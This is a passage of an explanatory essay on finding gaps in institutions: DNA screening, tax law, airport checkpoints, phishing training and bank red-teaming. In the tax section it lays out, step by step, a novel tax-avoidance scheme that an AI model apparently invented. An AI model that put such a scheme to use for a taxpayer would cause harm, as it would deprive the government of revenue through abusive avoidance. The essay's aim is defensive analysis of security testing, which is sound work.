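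In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four updated tools a harder test. Two did well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too much and one raised too many false alarms, but upgraded versions of both did better. The researchers expect sequence-based screening to become less effective as design tools improve, and they want replacements that predict what a sequence does. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, who worked on both studies, would like the original test to be repeated every six months.

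The team borrowed its approach to disclosure from software security. In a conversation published by Microsoft Research, Wittmann says the major screening systems had a fix within a week or two. The team told the wider industry around July 2024, through an association that now has more than 40 members in ten countries. It published a first version of its paper that December and the final one in *Science* in October 2025. Deciding what to publish took far longer than the first fix. Some experts wanted to publish everything so that people could build defences, while others wanted to publish nothing.

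The compromise was to publish the main results and leave the sensitive data and code with IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by risk. A committee checks who is requesting access and why, and gives reasons to applicants it turns down. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the arrangement going. This is a more careful way to store dangerous findings than most software projects have, but IBBIS now has to protect a collection that others may want to steal.

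A White House biosecurity official called the discovery the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity, meaning a flaw unknown to defenders. Diggans told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins. The fix may therefore not have prevented any attacks yet, as may be true of fixes for many of the extra software flaws that Mythos found. It was still worth making because a single successful attack could do enormous harm.

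An updated screening tool protects only the companies that use it, and some DNA sellers don't screen at all. In December 2006, a US government advisory board recommended that federally funded researchers buy only from sellers that screen (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. A presidential order then made screening a condition of funding, and another reversed that in 2025.

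The software fix took weeks, but the new policy came out on November 5, 2026, almost twenty years after the recommendation. It takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Researchers with federal funding must buy DNA and DNA-making machines from approved suppliers, which have to check both customers and orders. The policy doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories, other countries or machines already in use. The standards agency that has to enforce it may not get enough money to do so.

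### Finding tax loopholes before accountants do

The security researcher Bruce Schneier argued in *A Hacker's Mind* (2023) that people hack laws much as they hack computers. Someone who uses a tax loophole, for example, follows the wording of the law but defeats its purpose. Accountants now find such loopholes slowly and one at a time, but an AI system could search the whole tax code, combine rules that no single expert knows, and find loopholes faster than legislators can close them. Schneier thinks this could eventually favour defenders, because a government could search a bill for loopholes before passing it. Until then, AI would be searching a large body of old law that nobody has tested this way.

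Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme proposed a system called Shelter Check in December 2022. In *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023), they describe its aim as finding tax schemes before accountants and lawyers do. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), Congress, courts and academics could all use it.

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme later tested how well AI models could identify abusive tax schemes. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) uses 36 known American schemes, 29 of them from an IRS list of abusive transactions. Public descriptions leave out the details needed to copy a scheme, so a tax expert had to spend at least nine hours reconstructing each one. Many such experts charge over $1,000 an hour, and at that rate the dataset would have cost more than $324,000.

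In the most demanding test, two models received the relevant laws, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and had to invent a scheme. An expert graded the 72 results. Eighteen were fully workable, eleven from OpenAI's o1-preview and seven from Claude 3.5. One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. A taxpayer owns 90 percent of a shared investment fund. The fund makes two opposite bets, so that one gains whatever the other loses.
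2. The fund sells the losing bet at a loss of $100, and the taxpayer claims $90 of the loss.
3. Other investors put in money until the taxpayer's share falls to 10 percent.
4. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning bet for a gain of $100, and the taxpayer declares only $10 of it.

The taxpayer gets an $80 loss to set against other income, although the fund broke even. Congress has a rule against selling the losing half of such a pair and keeping the winning half, but this scheme avoids the rule by selling both halves in the same year. The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier example of the scheme.

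Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably invent workable schemes much more often, but checking the schemes may remain difficult. The researchers altered one step in each of the 36 known schemes to make the scheme unworkable, then asked newer models whether the result was at least legally arguable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the broken schemes, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. None of the three judged any of them correct, but this is little evidence of skill, because the researchers had kept rewriting the altered steps until no model accepted them as correct.

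Such a lenient checker would waste a lot of the experts' expensive time. Suppose a model invents 1,000 schemes and a quarter of them work, as in the test. If the checker passes every scheme that works and 20 out of every 36 that don't, the experts receive about 667 schemes, of which about 417 don't work.

Tax schemes are harder to test than software exploits, which can be run to see whether they work. Even an expert can't always say whether a tax scheme works. Under American law, a taxpayer who discloses a scheme can often avoid penalties by showing a reasonable legal basis for it, even if a court would eventually reject it. Some taxpayers just hope that nobody audits them. A scheme can therefore save money for years without being legal.

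Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, try to build the test copy that tax law lacks. They translate parts of the law into a formal model and let simulated taxpayers try whatever the model allows. A sequence of steps that earns an unusual profit is automatically flagged because it may be a loophole. This makes the search safe, but translating the law is slow and expensive. The translator must also choose one meaning for each phrase, so the model can miss the many loopholes that depend on ambiguous wording.

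Blair-Stanek and colleagues put the annual cost of such schemes to the US government at over $600 billion. That is too high because the IRS figure they cite covers all unpaid tax, including tax on income that people don't report. Better search would not reduce most of that. Blair-Stanek's team shared all 36 schemes with IRS researchers and published only five. But anyone with a good model can run a similar search, and a wealthy taxpayer has more to spend on each attempt than the IRS does.

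### Covert tests at airport checkpoints

The US government tests airport security by sending testers through real checkpoints with fake weapons and explosives. A mock-up with screeners who know about the test would show how the equipment works, but not how people behave after six hours of looking at luggage.

In 2015 ABC News reported that screeners from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had failed 67 of 70 undercover tests. One tester set off the metal detector, and the screener who then patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back. The full results were secret, but the agency's acting head lost his job over the published figure.

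The TSA already knew about these failures. Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that the agency's own tests had given similar results. John Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the 2015 tests, had told Congress that spring that serious weaknesses remained despite more than 100 federal audits and inspections, according to The Washington Times (2015). In written testimony, Roth hoped that the TSA's days of "simply ignoring the findings" were ending. Better searching would have added little, because the agency had not acted on what it already knew.

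The government ordered retraining for all screeners and new tests of the equipment. In his final report on the tests, which covered eight airports, Roth blamed the failures on technology, procedures and human error, The Washington Times reported in September. His investigators tested again in 2017, and a source told ABC News that a failure rate of 80 percent was "in the ballpark", according to Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests*. The source said the testers were secretaries and administrative workers with no special skill in smuggling.

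A fall from 95 to 80 percent would help against some attacks. If a plot needed three people to get through separately, its chance of success would drop from 86 to 51 percent. A lone attacker would still usually succeed. The improvement is also uncertain, because the 2017 figure is approximate and the two sets of tests may have differed in difficulty.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that TSA inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses from covert tests to a new process for fixing them (GAO, 2019). By September 2018, that process had formally resolved none. TSA had set no deadlines for the work and sometimes took months to decide which office should begin. A software company with nine serious flaws and no one assigned to fix them would be in a similar position, except that outsiders could find the flaws and set their own deadline.

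### Teaching staff not to click

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get people to open a harmful link or give away a password. A company can easily test its employees by sending them a fake phishing email and recording who clicks. The test doesn't require a copy of the system being tested, and it gives a clear result within hours. Most companies try to fix the weakness by training the people who fail.

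Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, measured how well phishing training works at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. They randomly divided more than 19,500 employees into five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails, drawn from ten designs, over eight months in 2023. Anyone in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. The other four groups got training, either a page to read or an interactive exercise, with advice that was either general or specific to the email.

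Trained employees failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Annual security training made no measurable difference, and people who had just completed it clicked about as often as people who had completed it a year earlier.

The choice of email mattered far more than training. Fewer than 2 percent of the control group clicked on a request to reset an Outlook password, but 31 percent clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy, and trained staff clicked at almost the same rates. A company that sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June would see clicks fall by more than 90 percent even if no one had learned anything. Many companies judge their training in roughly this way, without a control group.

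More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Those who completed an interactive exercise were 19 percent less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Among employees given pages to read, each additional completed session was associated with a higher risk of failing again. This may be because employees saw the training only after they had clicked, so those who completed several sessions had already clicked several times.

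Over the whole study, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once. The training reaches only those who have just failed, so it misses many who will fail later.

An attacker usually needs only one person to click. If 100 employees receive an email and each has a 10 percent chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 99.997 percent. Reducing each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points lowers that to 99.98 percent. The same arithmetic helps the defender when staff report suspicious emails. If each employee has a 10 percent chance of reporting the email, at least one almost certainly will, and the security team can then delete it from the other inboxes, although this works only if the report arrives before the damage is done.

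The trial covered one hospital system and counted clicks, not stolen passwords. But an earlier trial with 14,000 employees at another company also found no benefit from training. Ho and colleagues suggest spending the money on technical protection. A physical security key, for example, won't prove a user's identity to a fake site, and a password manager can withhold the password there. Both work even when the employee is tired, though neither stops every kind of phishing.

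### Tests that banks cannot refuse

All of these searches were voluntary, but the European Union now requires some financial firms to test their systems. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), selected firms must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, according to the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). The European Central Bank (ECB) oversees the tests for the largest banks in the euro area.

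The procedure comes from TIBER-EU, a framework that the ECB and national central banks developed for voluntary tests. Specialists first work out who might attack a particular bank and how. A red team then imitates those attackers on the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks, while only a few people at the bank know about the test. Afterwards the red team and the bank's defenders review the attack together, and the bank writes a repair plan. The largest banks must hire outside testers, which makes it harder for management to arrange an easy test.

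Testing live systems instead of a copy avoids missing servers that nobody remembered to copy. It also tests whether the security team notices intruders without a warning. The rules of engagement still prevent the red team from doing some of what criminals do.

ECB (2026) reports that the first three-year cycle of compulsory tests has begun and that more than 80 banking groups have received notice. Danish institutions had taken such tests voluntarily since 2019, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026). But officials discussing the compulsory tests in 2026 still spoke of lessons they expected to learn. One purpose of the ECB (2025) framework is to encourage joint analysis of the results, which would let one bank's test help the others.

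Britain has run a similar scheme called CBEST since 2014, and the Bank of England has published summaries of what the testers find. Most of the problems are familiar, such as weak passwords, carelessly stored login details, too few barriers inside the network and monitoring that misses intruders. As with the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC described, better upkeep would probably have helped these banks more than a more skilled red team.

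A test every three years may be too rare when attackers' tools change so fast. METR found that the length of task an AI model can handle was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would grow about 380-fold between tests. A bank could run cheaper automated searches in between and keep the full test for what those searches can't cover, especially how its staff react.

DORA requires banks to search for weaknesses and plan repairs. After the test, the bank receives an attestation that the test followed the rules, which customers could easily mistake for a certification that the bank is secure.

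### Where the search works best

| Case | Where testers can search | How they know an attack works | How the repair happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA screening | A full copy of the software | The software raises no flag, but the danger is only a prediction | An update within weeks, for companies that screen |
| Tax law | On paper, or in a partial formal model | An expert's opinion, and in the end a court's | New law or new tax rules |
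| Airport checkpoints | Live checkpoints only | The tester gets through | New equipment, new procedures and retraining |
| Phishing | Live staff, at little cost | Someone clicks | Training does little, technical protection does more |
| Banks | Live systems | The red team reaches its target | The bank's own plan, with a supervisor watching |

AI can help most with DNA screening and tax law, where searching means trying huge numbers of combinations. The Microsoft team could test about 76,000 variants, while the inspector general's office managed 70 trips through a checkpoint. AI could write more convincing phishing emails, but the hospital's ordinary ones already fooled almost a third of the staff, so better ones would reveal little that the hospital didn't know.

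A weakness is easier to confirm in a checkpoint than in a tax law because someone can watch the attack succeed. Defenders have the harder task here too, since a week of successful searches doesn't prove that retraining has removed a weakness that one smuggled fake bomb was enough to prove.

Institutions differ from software most in how they are repaired. A corrected line of code does the same thing every time it runs, but a retrained screener may forget, get bored or leave, and a replacement then needs the same training. Suppose training cuts a failure rate from 20 percent to 10, a third of staff leave each year, and nobody trains their replacements. After two years only 44 percent of the trained staff remain, and the failure rate is back up to about 16 percent even if none of them has forgotten anything. Where possible, it makes more sense to put the repair into equipment or software, such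 as a door that opens only with a badge, because it then doesn't depend on regular retraining.

The method therefore works almost as well as it does for code when the institution's weak point is software, as in DNA screening. Elsewhere it is still useful for finding out how bad a problem is. The 2015 airport tests did this very well, although the government then struggled to fix the problem they revealed.

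### Who can close a gap

The owner of a program can usually change it, but the person who finds an institutional gap, the person who could close it and the person it harms may all work in different places. Roth's office could test the checkpoints and recommend changes that only the TSA could make. Microsoft's researchers could show screening companies how to improve their software, but they couldn't require any company to adopt the improvements.

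Only a legislature can close some gaps. The November policy on DNA orders could set conditions for federal money, but as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out, only Congress can close the gap for other buyers. (NTI is a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.) Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds unusual support for a law covering those buyers, including from both parties and the industry, but names deadlock in Congress as an obstacle.

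Industry support for a binding rule makes sense, because screening costs money that less careful competitors don't spend, and a rule would make every company spend it. Epstein and colleagues describe how competition can weaken screening when there is no such rule. In 2009 two large DNA manufacturers proposed a faster, cheaper screen that left out human experts. Critics said it was less effective than what many companies already did, and its backers withdrew it within months. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which the companies under a rule gain too much influence over what it requires.

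Agencies can close some gaps themselves, but courts may require them to seek public comment first, which a software company doesn't have to do before releasing a patch. The IRS used to add a scheme to its list of abusive transactions by publishing a notice, after which anyone who used the scheme had to report it. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that the IRS had to ask for public comment before listing a scheme. This protects taxpayers from arbitrary rules, but it also gives the scheme's users more time.

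### When someone wants the gap to stay open

People who benefit from a legal gap can legally lobby to keep it, whereas hardly anyone openly defends a software flaw. Spies and criminals may want the flaw to stay open, but they can't lobby the software's maker to leave it there.

People who benefit from a loophole often have stronger reasons to defend it than everyone else has to close it. Suppose a loophole saves 1,000 taxpayers $1 million each. The lost $1 billion costs 150 million other taxpayers less than $7 apiece. Each of the 1,000 can afford to hire a lobbyist, while hardly any of the others will even write a letter to object. Finding the loophole with AI doesn't change these incentives, and the people who would have to close it may have known about it for years.

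Two American cases show how much fixing a flaw in the law depends on who stands to lose. The tax law of December 2017 accidentally gave farmers a large tax break for selling crops to cooperatives instead of to private grain companies. The private companies risked losing their suppliers and complained loudly, and Congress corrected the mistake the following March. Managers of private investment funds, however, can still treat part of their pay as an investment gain, taxed at a top federal rate of 20 percent instead of 37. Presidents of both parties have called for an end to this, but in 2022 Senate leaders dropped even a limited change to win the last vote they needed.

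Defenders of the fund managers' tax treatment say it is a fair reward for taking risks. It is also harder to find flaws in laws than in software because people may disagree about what a law was meant to prevent, and so about whether it has a flaw at all. Programmers can ask whoever designed the software, but a law has hundreds of authors, and some may have voted for it because of the clause that others call a loophole.

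Institutions can also benefit from leaving a gap alone. An agency that admits a 95 percent failure rate risks hearings and dismissals, so its managers may prefer not to test, or to keep the results secret. Phishing training is a multibillion-dollar business, and regulators and insurers often expect it, so a hospital has reasons to continue the training even if it does almost nothing.

Outside testers, such as an inspector general or the red teams that DORA requires, make it harder to hide a weakness. Deadlines also help. Publishing how many findings are still open, and for how long, would add pressure to fix them without telling attackers what the weaknesses are. Publishing a loophole in full is riskier than publishing a software flaw, because users can't install an update to protect themselves and accountants can legally start using the loophole the same day.

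The best time to search a new law for flaws is before the vote, when nobody yet depends on them and legislators can remove one by changing a sentence. SQLite's developers had the same advantage when Google's AI found a flaw in their code before release. Accountants can search a published bill just as early, but they can't use a flaw if Congress removes it first. Two of the 36 schemes in the Shelter Check tests came from flaws in the wording of the 2017 tax law, which Congress passed about seven weeks after the bill was introduced. Experts who need nine hours to reconstruct one known scheme could not have searched a bill of that size in that time, but AI models could at least have given them a list of places to look.
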